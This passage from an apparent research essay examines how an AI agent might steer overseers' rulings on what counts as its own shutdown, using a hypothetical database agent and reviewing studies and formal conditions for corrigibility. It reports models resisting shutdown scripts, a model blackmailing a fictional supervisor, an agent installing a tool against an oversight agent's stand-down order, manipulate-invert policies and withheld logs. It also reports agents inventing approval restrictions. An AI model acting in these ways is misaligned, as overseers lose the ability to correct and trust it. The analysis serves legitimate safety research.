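In sycophancy, the user influences the model, which is the reverse of the worry about the database agent, but it could still distort a ruling. Suppose the overseer says in passing that the pause in Case X is surely just maintenance. A sycophantic agent might then describe the case in a way that supports this, and the overseer's own hasty first thought would look like technical advice. Checking which answer the agent stood to gain from wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would have no preferred answer of its own.

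Developers now discuss these tendencies in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Its evidence on deliberate manipulation is less clear. In a test of running influence campaigns, a variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. The test also measures what a model can do when asked to manipulate people, not whether it would do so unasked.

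OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons in writing about how somebody will grade or reward it. This is relevant to the incentive argument, which depends on the agent considering the overseer's verdict when it plans. But a model can think about its grader without trying to manipulate anyone. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

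### What agents ask, and what they leave out

Deployed AI agents already ask people to make many decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These classifications were made by Claude. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

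The popularity of menus matters because whoever writes the options also decides what to leave out. In Case X, the database agent could ask whether to restart the five instances now or after the maintenance. Both options leave out the possibility that the pause is a shutdown request, even though the question looks considerate.

When a rule requires an agent to ask, the available evidence is fairly reassuring. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave a model policies that either required approval for an action or allowed the action without it. When the policy required approval, the model acted without it in only 2 of 600 cases. The model also seemed to ask too often when it was free to act, but most of that effect disappeared after three tasks with incomplete prompts were excluded. Case X has no such rule, so such obedience doesn't help much there.

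The questions an agent asks can be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. These prompts typically showed a command but not its effects, so a user who approved a routine-looking setup script also approved whatever it contained. Similarly, the prompt "stop all twelve instances?" describes the command accurately but leaves out the script that will go on buying storage. An interface designer could cause this omission even if the agent had no stake in it, and the overseer would be just as badly informed.

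An answer can also change after somebody has given it. Agents that run for a long time often summarize their work so far and continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that these summaries sometimes record restrictions that nobody imposed, mostly because the agent had earlier reasoned that an ordinary action needed approval. In the original set-up, about 5.0% of summaries contained an invented restriction. Replacing the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" with a more specific one cut this to 1.8%, and on fresh tasks the same change cut the rate from 1.8% to 0.3%. When the researchers planted false approvals in the summaries, adding a correct statement of the permissions only partly overrode them.

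The database agent's twelve instances would have to pass the overseer's rulings to one another in a form like this. If one instance wrote "operators confirmed that pauses are maintenance" after a conversation about a single pause, the others might treat this as a general ruling. The mistake would be hard to find later unless somebody had kept the overseer's own words.

### Approval after many requests

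Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take an action, but reject 39% of the whole plans it shows them. Most individual actions are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

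On those figures, a request that an overseer ought to refuse would get through 83% of the time early on and 95% later. An agent could therefore improve its chances of approval by waiting until its overseer had been approving routine actions all morning.

The figures probably exaggerate the problem for someone who oversees a company's databases, because the testers' own files were never at risk in the test environment. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so refusals may be rarer later on partly because people who click quickly get through more requests. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic check that replaces most permission requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the other 11% would get through.

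Evidence from ordinary work fits the same pattern, but has another possible explanation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

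Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments reflects habit more than justified trust. But the agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, and better code would also attract fewer comments. The researchers didn't measure code quality directly and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. The comparison with human code doesn't help, because both explanations predict that approval rates would rise only for the agents.

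Other factors matter besides the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action as it came up. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

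The people with standing rules saw fewer requests, about 11 instead of 18, but approved more of the excessive actions. They let through about 60% of them, compared with about 40% when people judged every action. This was because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, people had individually approved 133. A company that tells its agent to ask about every ambiguous pause has also chosen "ask". It can still decide each case, but it may not decide any more carefully when the case comes up.

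A tired overseer approves whichever answer to Case X the agent proposes. The overseer will say yes to "I'll treat this as maintenance and carry on, OK?" and also to "I'll treat this as a shutdown request and stop, OK?" Fatigue could therefore help either the plain maximiser or the utility-indifferent agent, even though their incentives favour opposite answers.

Some evidence suggests that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience, but don't stop supervising it. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to about 9%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a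 sensible way to supervise a coding agent, but it makes trigger questions harder to settle. The agent has to classify each interruption, and an overseer who has stopped reading its questions won't answer when it asks whether the interruption was a request to shut down.

### Does tired approval train the next agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that poor supervision could feed back into training. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues expect tired overseers to approve an AI agent's plans quickly if the explanation reads well. Developers may then treat these approvals as signs of success and train the next version on them. That version would learn to write confident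 summaries and simplified plans that people can skim, which would make careful supervision even harder.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved requests more often as the requests accumulated, and Wen and colleagues found that training on imperfect human judgements can make errors harder for people to catch. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two effects are connected, but they call the loop "potential" and report no experiment comparing a model trained on alert people's approvals with one trained on tired people's. They also can't say how much weight developers give such approvals in training.

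The argument may put too much emphasis on fatigue. Wen and colleagues based one of their rewards on judgments from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, and training on it still produced a large rise in wrong answers that readers accepted. Rested overseers would presumably give better feedback than exhausted ones, but a model can learn from any mistakes they make consistently. With trigger questions, even a consistent preference for short explanations might be enough. Without being taught anything about shutdown, an agent could learn to leave the delegated jobs out of its descriptions because that would get quicker approvals.

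### Do models act to avoid shutdown?

None of this requires a model to care whether it keeps running. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment on that question, and Thorstad describes their results in detail. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

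When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with the task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. The resistance disappeared when they told the models how to shut down, which was to keep requesting the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the model it was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it. A model trying to preserve itself should have found this reason especially unwelcome. The result fits better with models that had conflicting signals about whether to finish their task.

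It also suggests that some of the resistance came from an unclear definition. A model told to allow a shutdown may not realise that this means requesting another maths problem. The researchers could clarify this because they knew exactly what they meant by shutdown. The database agent's operators would first have to decide what they mean by it, and the agent would be describing the choices to them while they decided.

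In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This was one model in one invented situation, and the scenario made the shutdown obvious and gave the model material for blackmail, so the result is only weak evidence of how models ask people questions that look honest.

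Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He rejects the inference that future systems will therefore resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He gives four reasons why the results of Schlatter and colleagues offer little support for this inference. Nothing in the maths task could cause significant harm. It was one study of one task. Once the models had instructions to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4 alone. Finally, further clarification removed the resistance in the later tests.

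These are strong objections to that inference. Case X only requires an agent to act as if it values finishing its work, and the first round of the maths experiment suggests that models with a task and no instructions about shutdown can do this. But those models responded to a shutdown they already knew about by finding a way to keep working. Nobody tested whether they would have tried to change a person's mind about what the shutdown was.

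### The nearest thing to Case X

None of these experiments has a model ask people whether something counts as its own shutdown. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) resembles the asking part, in that one agent submits a proposal to another for approval. In some conditions the first agent must accept the reviewer's decision, and in others it is instructed to get approval by any means. But the reviewer is also an AI system, and the first agent's motive to influence it comes from the instructions.

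*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) uses logs to reconstruct the closest match, an incident from real use. The head of a research project asked an agent whether it had any insights from that day. The agent replied, correctly, that the system had a configuration problem, and presented a tool from some recently forwarded material as the solution. The researcher, who usually mixed Spanish and English, answered "continué", meaning "keep talking", but the word could also have meant "go ahead". The agent announced that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began at once, although a second agent responsible for oversight had ordered it to stand down and that order was still in force.

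As in Case X, the agent had to interpret a person's ambiguous action. It chose the interpretation that let it continue. It had also encouraged a favorable response beforehand by presenting the tool as the answer to a real problem, without saying anything false about that problem.

This incident differs from Case X in that the ambiguous remark was about permission to install something, whereas in Case X the stop signal is unclear. The agent never asked what the researcher meant, so the incident is closer to a failure to ask than to a manipulative question. It is also a single case, and the logs record what the agent did but not why. An agent with no stake in the matter could have misread the remark in the same way.

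## When does explaining a case become manipulating the answer?

Before the researcher in that incident said "continué", the agent had described a real configuration problem and presented a tool as the solution. An agent that asks about Case Y also has to describe the case first, so its builders have to decide which kinds of influence to accept, because they can't forbid all of it.

### Two true descriptions of Case Y

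Suppose the twelve instances are about to stop, and the agent tells the overseer that the delegated jobs are like contractors finishing work for a firm that has closed. Facts support this comparison, since the backup, the file transfer and the storage-buying script are separate programs that will receive no new instructions and would run the same way if somebody else had started them. An overseer who thinks of them as contractors will probably rule that the agent is shut down.

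The agent could instead compare the jobs to a person's hands still moving. Facts support this comparison too. The jobs run only because the agent started them, they carry out its plans, and the script spends money through the agent's account. An overseer who accepts the comparison will probably rule that the agent is still running.

An agent that gives both comparisons has to put one first, and an agent that gives neither still has to choose which facts to list. Saying nothing also affects the answer, and volunteering too much can as well. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that tries to keep its principal, the person it works for, able to correct it. The agent sees a bird outside the window and considers reporting its thoughts about the bird in case they are flawed. It decides not to, partly because the report might distract the principal from something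 more important, "subtly disempowering them".

Armstrong, in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, concludes that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, although extreme manipulation is still different. Even a well-meaning adviser simplifies, leaves out arguably relevant details and stresses whatever helps the listener to follow. A skilled manipulator does the same, and can also manipulate while telling the whole truth, by choosing the order in which to present it. Armstrong thinks the only difference is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. But rewarding an AI for improving the listener's understanding would make it aim to produce a particular state of mind in the listener.

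A reader objected that, on this account, a teacher who helps a student understand something is manipulating the student. Another reader argued that improving someone's understanding isn't enough to rule out manipulation, and gave an example with two gambles that also works for Case Y. Suppose the overseer thinks leaving the jobs running would cost $2,000 and stopping them would cost $1,000, when the true figures are $6,000 and $4,000. The overseer is wrong about both but would still correctly choose to stop them. If the agent accurately explains why stopping the jobs would cost $4,000, the overseer knows more but makes the worse choice of leaving them running.

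### A standard based on results

Carey and Everitt don't try to say which explanations are manipulative. They set conditions on what happens, so that people ask for shutdown when they need it and the agent then shuts down. In notation close to theirs, $H=0$ means that the human requests shutdown, and $S=0$ means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. $U$ is the human's utility, not the agent's, and 0 is a neutral level. $U_{S=0}$ is the utility the human would get from a shutdown, $I$ is the information the human has when deciding, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. There are three conditions:

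- Obedience: the agent shuts down if the human requests it, $P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information available, continuing is worse in expectation than shutting down, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U - U_{S=0} \mid I] < 0 \implies H=0$.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on average, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

The term $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ stands for a shutdown request inserted from outside, whether or not the agent's behaviour would have led to one. Without this term, an agent that made sure nobody requested shutdown would count as perfectly obedient. Caution prevents the agent from making its own shutdown harmful. For example, the database agent might arrange for the company's databases to fail whenever it stops, and then even a vigilant overseer would have no reason to stop it.

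Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that the human's expected utility is then at least 0. In some situations, shutdown is the better option given what the human knows. A vigilant human requests it, an obedient agent shuts down, and the human gets exactly the utility of a shutdown. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Averaging over every situation gives

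$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0,$$

where the last step is the caution condition.

A vigilant overseer's decision depends on the information they have. Suppose operators have paused five instances, and the other seven have a 70% chance of doing useful work, worth 4 to the company, and a 30% chance of corrupting data, worth −10. Shutdown is worth 0. If a log shows which is happening, a vigilant overseer requests shutdown only when the instances are corrupting data. Without the log, continuing is worth $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 10 = -0.2$, so a vigilant overseer requests shutdown every time. An agent that wants to keep running therefore has a reason to provide the log.

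But if the chance of corruption is only 10%, continuing without the log is worth $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 10 = 2.6$. With the log, the company would have expected 3.6. The overseer no longer needs to request shutdown, and the agent could hide the log without breaking any of the conditions. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but that claim seems too strong in a case like this.

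### The right result without control

An agent could also get the right result without any human controlling it. In Carey and Everitt's example, some users want to keep talking to a chatbot and others don't. One policy follows the user's instruction without manipulating them. Another, "manipulate-invert", manipulates the user into giving the opposite of the instruction they would otherwise have given, then does the opposite of what they say, so it still shuts down when the user would want it to. Carey and Everitt call such a policy "shutdown aligned", but it isn't shutdown instructable because it disobeys the user.

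The database agent could do this with a form so full of double negatives that overseers usually tick the wrong box. The agent knows this, so it takes each answer to mean its opposite. The company gets the outcomes it wants until an overseer reads the form carefully and ticks the right box, which the agent then reverses.

Carey and Everitt describe what is wrong here using "non-obstruction", an idea from the AI researcher Alexander Turner. A policy is non-obstructive over a range of possible changes in people's values, and the resulting changes in their behaviour, if people would always do at least as well as they would by shutting the agent down. The manipulate-invert chatbot fails this test because a user who simply wants it to obey gets −1, compared with 0 from a shutdown.

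"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" proves that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves people vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. The proof that non-obstruction requires both conditions takes any policy that sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, and gives the human new values under which that failure is extremely bad. This is why the conditions have to hold with probability one. The equivalence doesn't include caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still have made itself indispensable.

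The theorem gives a reason to care how the agent asks about Case Y even if its steering usually leads to good rulings. But the conditions are hard to check because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and Carey and Everitt point out that builders who knew that utility could mostly do without instructions. The same difficulty limits their algorithm, which maximises reward subject to the three conditions.

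### What the conditions allow

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent can still manipulate people in other ways, such as by influencing their moods or their instructions about things other than shutdown. The manipulation only has to come with enough benefit that continuing is still better than stopping. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Such an agent could even manipulate somebody into being vigilant. The database agent might frighten an overseer into requesting shutdown at every pause, and the overseer would still count as vigilant because a vigilant human is allowed to ask too often.

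Another approach is to require honesty as well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate rewards, ranked from waiting for the human's decision at the top to ordinary usefulness at the bottom. The reward for honesty is +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true and −1 otherwise. That would stop the agent from inventing facts about the delegated jobs. But the facts supporting "contractors" and those supporting "hands" are all true, so the agent would score +1 whichever set it chose to present. Nayebi also proves that an agent can satisfy the main criteria for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer is vigilant.

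Carey and Everitt's definitions leave a further gap, although this is an inference and not a result they state. Obedience is a condition on $S=0$, which means whatever counts as shut down. If the overseer's answer in Case Y decides what counts, the agent can become obedient by changing that answer. In the earlier example, the agent had a 90% chance of stopping all its delegated jobs, so if those jobs have to stop, it shuts down on request with probability 0.9 and fails the test. If the overseer accepts the contractors comparison, stopping the twelve instances is enough, so the agent shuts down with probability 1 and passes. Its behavior is the same under either answer, so builders who insist on perfect obedience give it a reason to seek the more lenient one.

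Checking for caution might reveal the problem, but only if everyone uses the same definition of shutdown throughout. Suppose a full shutdown is worth 0 to the company, stopping only the instances is worth −2 because the script keeps spending, and letting the agent continue is worth −1. The agent isn't cautious under the lenient definition, because the shutdown it offers is worth −2. But the builders may have checked caution earlier, with a full shutdown in mind, and checked obedience only after the ruling, in which case the agent passes both checks. A vigilant overseer who requests shutdown to save the company from losing 1 then makes it lose 2 instead.

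Changing what counts as a request is easier to detect. Operators might pause five instances because the agent is doing damage. If the agent has steered the answer to Case X so that this pause doesn't count as a request, then nobody has requested shutdown when it was needed, which violates the vigilance condition.

Carey and Everitt discuss the difficulty of defining shutdown, including for a system that has outsourced its work to other agents. They say the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. This favours a strict answer in Case Y. But a backup that finishes after the last instance stops also influences the world, and the company probably wants that influence.

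### Intent, covertness and harm

A direct definition of manipulation might do better. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive isn't enough by itself, because a system may never act on it. The same behaviour can count as manipulation by one of the other three criteria but not by another, as in these invented versions of Case Y.

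| What the agent does | Intent? | Covert? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the script because training rewarded short explanations | no | yes | yes |
| Openly asks for a lenient ruling and makes the overseer feel guilty until they agree | yes | no | yes |
| Secretly picks the contractors comparison to get a lenient ruling, and the jobs end harmlessly | yes | yes | no |

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends to do something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is hard to establish because we can't easily read a language model's plans and picture of the world from outside. We can test for intent indirectly by checking whether the system adapts when its influence would have different consequences. If the agent says "contractors" when it would gain from a lenient ruling and "hands" when it would gain from a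 strict one, intent is a likely explanation.

Asking the agent what it is trying to achieve in the conversation might also help. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested this in a discussion of Armstrong's post *The limits of corrigibility*. If the AI admits that it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, it has to keep its other answers consistent with the lie, and further questions may expose it. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can still mislead. The database agent, for example, could truthfully say that it is trying to get Case Y classified, whichever answer it wants. Another participant, Wei Dai, described an honest AI with a skewed understanding of moral philosophy. It tries to make its arguments easy to follow, which also makes them very convincing, and no question about its motives would reveal a problem.

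*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, suggests other ways to attribute intent, including by looking at the designers' aims or, as in negligence, at the system's foreseeable effects. This could cover the agent that leaves out the script. The agent had no plan, but its builders could have foreseen that rewarding short explanations would lead it to omit some facts.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. When people know about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert, and treats covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes fails. An agent can also steer people openly, as in the Bayesian persuasion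 example, where the overseer knew exactly how the agent had chosen its test. A company can't just ask its overseers whether they noticed any influence, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

Harm is the least useful of the three for Case Y. To measure it, somebody has to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened and decide which changes were bad. The script's spending is easy to count, but it is harder to say whether a backup still running overnight is a leftover part of the agent or work the company wanted anyway, which is the question the overseer had to answer in the first place.

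*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason. This seems the best general definition of those considered here, because it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. It would count both the guilt trip and a deliberate omission of the script as manipulation. But an overseer could check every fact behind the contractors comparison and the hands comparison, find nothing wrong, and still not know which one should decide the case.

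### When overseers have no settled view

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong imagines a valet whose elderly billionaire employer asks for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet could sway him by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. The valet would do better to choose a representative selection, or to ask for the billionaire's criteria and choose photos relevant to them. But then the billionaire decides to give his money to charity, and he has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he has no settled criteria that a selection of information could represent. The valet could get him to focus on administrative costs, health or animals, and any of these would fit his ideas.

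Overseers who have never thought about delegated jobs are in a similar position. Psychologists call preferences "constructed" if people form them when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of retrieving an answer they already had. Concepts can be unsettled in the same way. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that energy and inertial mass made sense only in a Newtonian universe, and that the discovery that the speed of light is constant broke those concepts. People who used the old word "mass" hadn't chosen between the concepts that could replace it. *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought* points out that thinking there is a fact to learn about our values doesn't establish that there is one. Similarly, an overseer's feeling that they are discovering what they always meant by "shut down" doesn't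 establish that they had already settled on a meaning.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of problem formally. A person's reward function is $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$. If no policy is best under every $\theta$ the person could reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to choose which $\theta$ to use. In Case Y, the overseer could come to see the jobs as contractors or as hands, and these states favour different rulings. There are at least three plausible ways to choose between the states.

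The company could use as its standard the answer overseers would give with full, balanced information. This works if they disagree only because some of them don't know about the script. It fails if an overseer who reads everything would rule "shut down" when the contractors comparison comes first and "not shut down" when the hands comparison comes first. Both presentations contain the same facts and give the comparisons equal space, so the standard supports two opposite answers. Choosing between them requires a value judgement, as Carroll and colleagues say of idealised preferences in general.

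An AI could also harm its overseer by trying to find out what they would say if they were better informed. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AI systems by how much they work out about what users want. Systems near the top predict what users would say if they knew more or thought better. Yudkowsky warns that using such predictions to write queries could expose people to "cognitive hazards". In his example, the AI tells a user that a superhuman version of them would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes and that it might change their mind about some things, then asks whether they want to check if this is a valid argument. Checking could itself harm the user. The page advises that, unless people trust the AI's model of them a great deal, the AI should warn them that further knowledge might change their mind rather than do what it thinks they would have told it.

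Another standard compares the overseers' answer with what they would have said without the agent. Carroll and colleagues similarly measure influence against how a person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing. In Case Y, the overseer might have looked at a dashboard, seen no instances running and said that the agent was shut down. The agent wouldn't have influenced that answer, but it would be wrong by the overseer's own standards if they would have cared about the script had they known about it. "Without the agent" is also unclear. If the agent had never existed, there would be no delegated jobs to ask about, and if a colleague had explained the jobs instead, the answer would depend on the colleague. Carroll and colleagues accept that an inaction baseline is hard to define in practice, and that this standard gives up on the AI helping people improve their views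 beyond where they would have gone anyway.

The company could also tell overseers afterwards exactly how the agent asked, and keep only the answers they still endorse. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that recommender systems could similarly ask users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This would catch cases where an overseer felt tricked, but the agent's influence may also have changed how the overseer judges that influence. In the 2024 paper's example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 beforehand, but the exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates further exposure at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time of each exposure gains from converting him if there are at least three rounds, and Bob approves afterwards.

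An overseer who has come to see the delegated jobs as contractors may likewise think that "contractors" was simply a good explanation. An overseer who learns of the agent's motive could also make the opposite error and withdraw a sensible ruling out of annoyance that the agent had wanted it.

These standards are still useful together. If an overseer gives the same answer whichever comparison comes first, reaches it from a colleague's explanation too, and still endorses it after reading the agent's plans, there is little reason to think steering determined the answer. If the results differ, the overseers are choosing what counts as shutdown, and treating their answer as a fact the agent discovered would hide that choice.

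Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI that can change people's preferences. Each of them either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious was their own proposal, which considers only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every state the person could reach:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

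Here $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that a person in state $\theta$ would expect, and $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In Case Y, this rule could forbid the agent from asking at all. An overseer who comes to see the jobs as hands will be glad it asked, but one who comes to see them as contractors may think it wasted ten minutes and wish it hadn't asked.

Carroll and colleagues recognise that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes. They see a trade-off between favouring inaction and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. In Case Y, inaction also costs money, because the script keeps buying storage while nobody asks about it. The company will have to make the judgement itself, preferably before anyone requests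 a shutdown, because until then a utility-indifferent agent has nothing to gain from either answer.

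## Can the agent be designed so that it has no reason to steer answers?

Builders who can't say exactly which explanations are manipulative might try to design an agent that gains nothing from manipulation. They could give it the goal of getting the true answer, make it ignore its own effect on the answer, prevent it from influencing the answer, or train it on people's opinions of actions it didn't take. Each design works only under certain assumptions, which tend to fail for questions about shutdown.

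### Wanting the true answer

The plain maximiser in Case X prefers the answer "not a request" because it values its work and not the overseer's wishes. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as an assistance game, the agent instead maximises a reward function it shares with the human. Only the human knows this function, so the agent has to infer it from what the human says and does. The overseer's answer is then evidence about what is worth doing, and distorting it would only mislead the agent.

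*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies this idea to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. If the robot decides alone, it can expect at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action only when $U > 0$, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Waiting is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is better whenever $U$ could be either positive or negative.

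In the earlier version of Case X, the seven running instances have a 10% chance of corrupting data, which would lose the company 10, and otherwise do work worth 4. Letting them carry on is worth 2.6 to the company on average, or 3.6 if the overseer can see whether they are corrupting data and stop them if so. An agent that shares the company's goals values these outcomes as the company does, so it asks an overseer who knows. It also has no reason to push for "carry on", because it too loses 10 if the overseer wrongly gives that answer.

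Everitt and colleagues describe a broader class of "direct learning" agents, which try to optimise the reward function the user intends and treat whatever the user provides as data about it. Such an agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about that function, provided that:

- the data affect the world only through the agent's own actions;
- the data tell the agent nothing about how the world will develop;
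- the rewards don't depend on the data.

All of these assumptions can fail in Case X. Operators will also hear about the overseer's ruling, and if it says that pauses count as shutdown requests, they will probably pause instances less often. An agent that sincerely thought the company did too much maintenance might seek that ruling for the company's good. An overseer might also mention that a replacement system arrives on Friday, so the agent could choose questions to learn about the company's plans.

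The last assumption is the most doubtful, because overseers with no settled view partly form their preference in the act of ruling. A direct learner aims to find the true answer, but that gives little protection against steering if neither answer was true before the overseers ruled.

The overseer may also make mistakes. Carey and Everitt note that CIRL agents may ignore instructions from people who are less than rational, or when their own prior beliefs are inaccurate. In the example above, suppose the overseer gives the wrong instruction with probability $e$, whichever instruction is right. Asking is then worth

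$$3.6(1-e) - 1 \times e = 3.6 - 4.6e,$$

which falls below 2.6 once $e$ exceeds about 22%. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators were wrong at least 31% of the time. Now suppose the agent wrongly puts the chance of corruption at 1%. It values carrying on at 3.86 and asking at $3.96 - 4.06e$, so it stops asking if it expects the overseer to be wrong more than about 2.5% of the time. An overconfident agent needs correction more but sees less point in asking for it.

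Carey and Everitt give conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever it should. The agent must know what the human values, know what the human has observed, and be able to control whether it shuts down. The human must also never request shutdown unnecessarily. If a routine pause counts as a shutdown request, operators break that last condition every time they pause a machine to patch it.

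A CIRL agent may manipulate people and then correct for it. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator prefers one of three actions, and manipulation makes the operator report a different one. The agent's best policy is to manipulate the operator and then correct for the change when it interprets the report, like the agent that reversed the answers on its confusing form. If the agent is wrong about how manipulation changes the report, it picks the wrong action every time.

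### When the agent and the overseer know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, ask the person whether to run it, or give up, which is worth 0.

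| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

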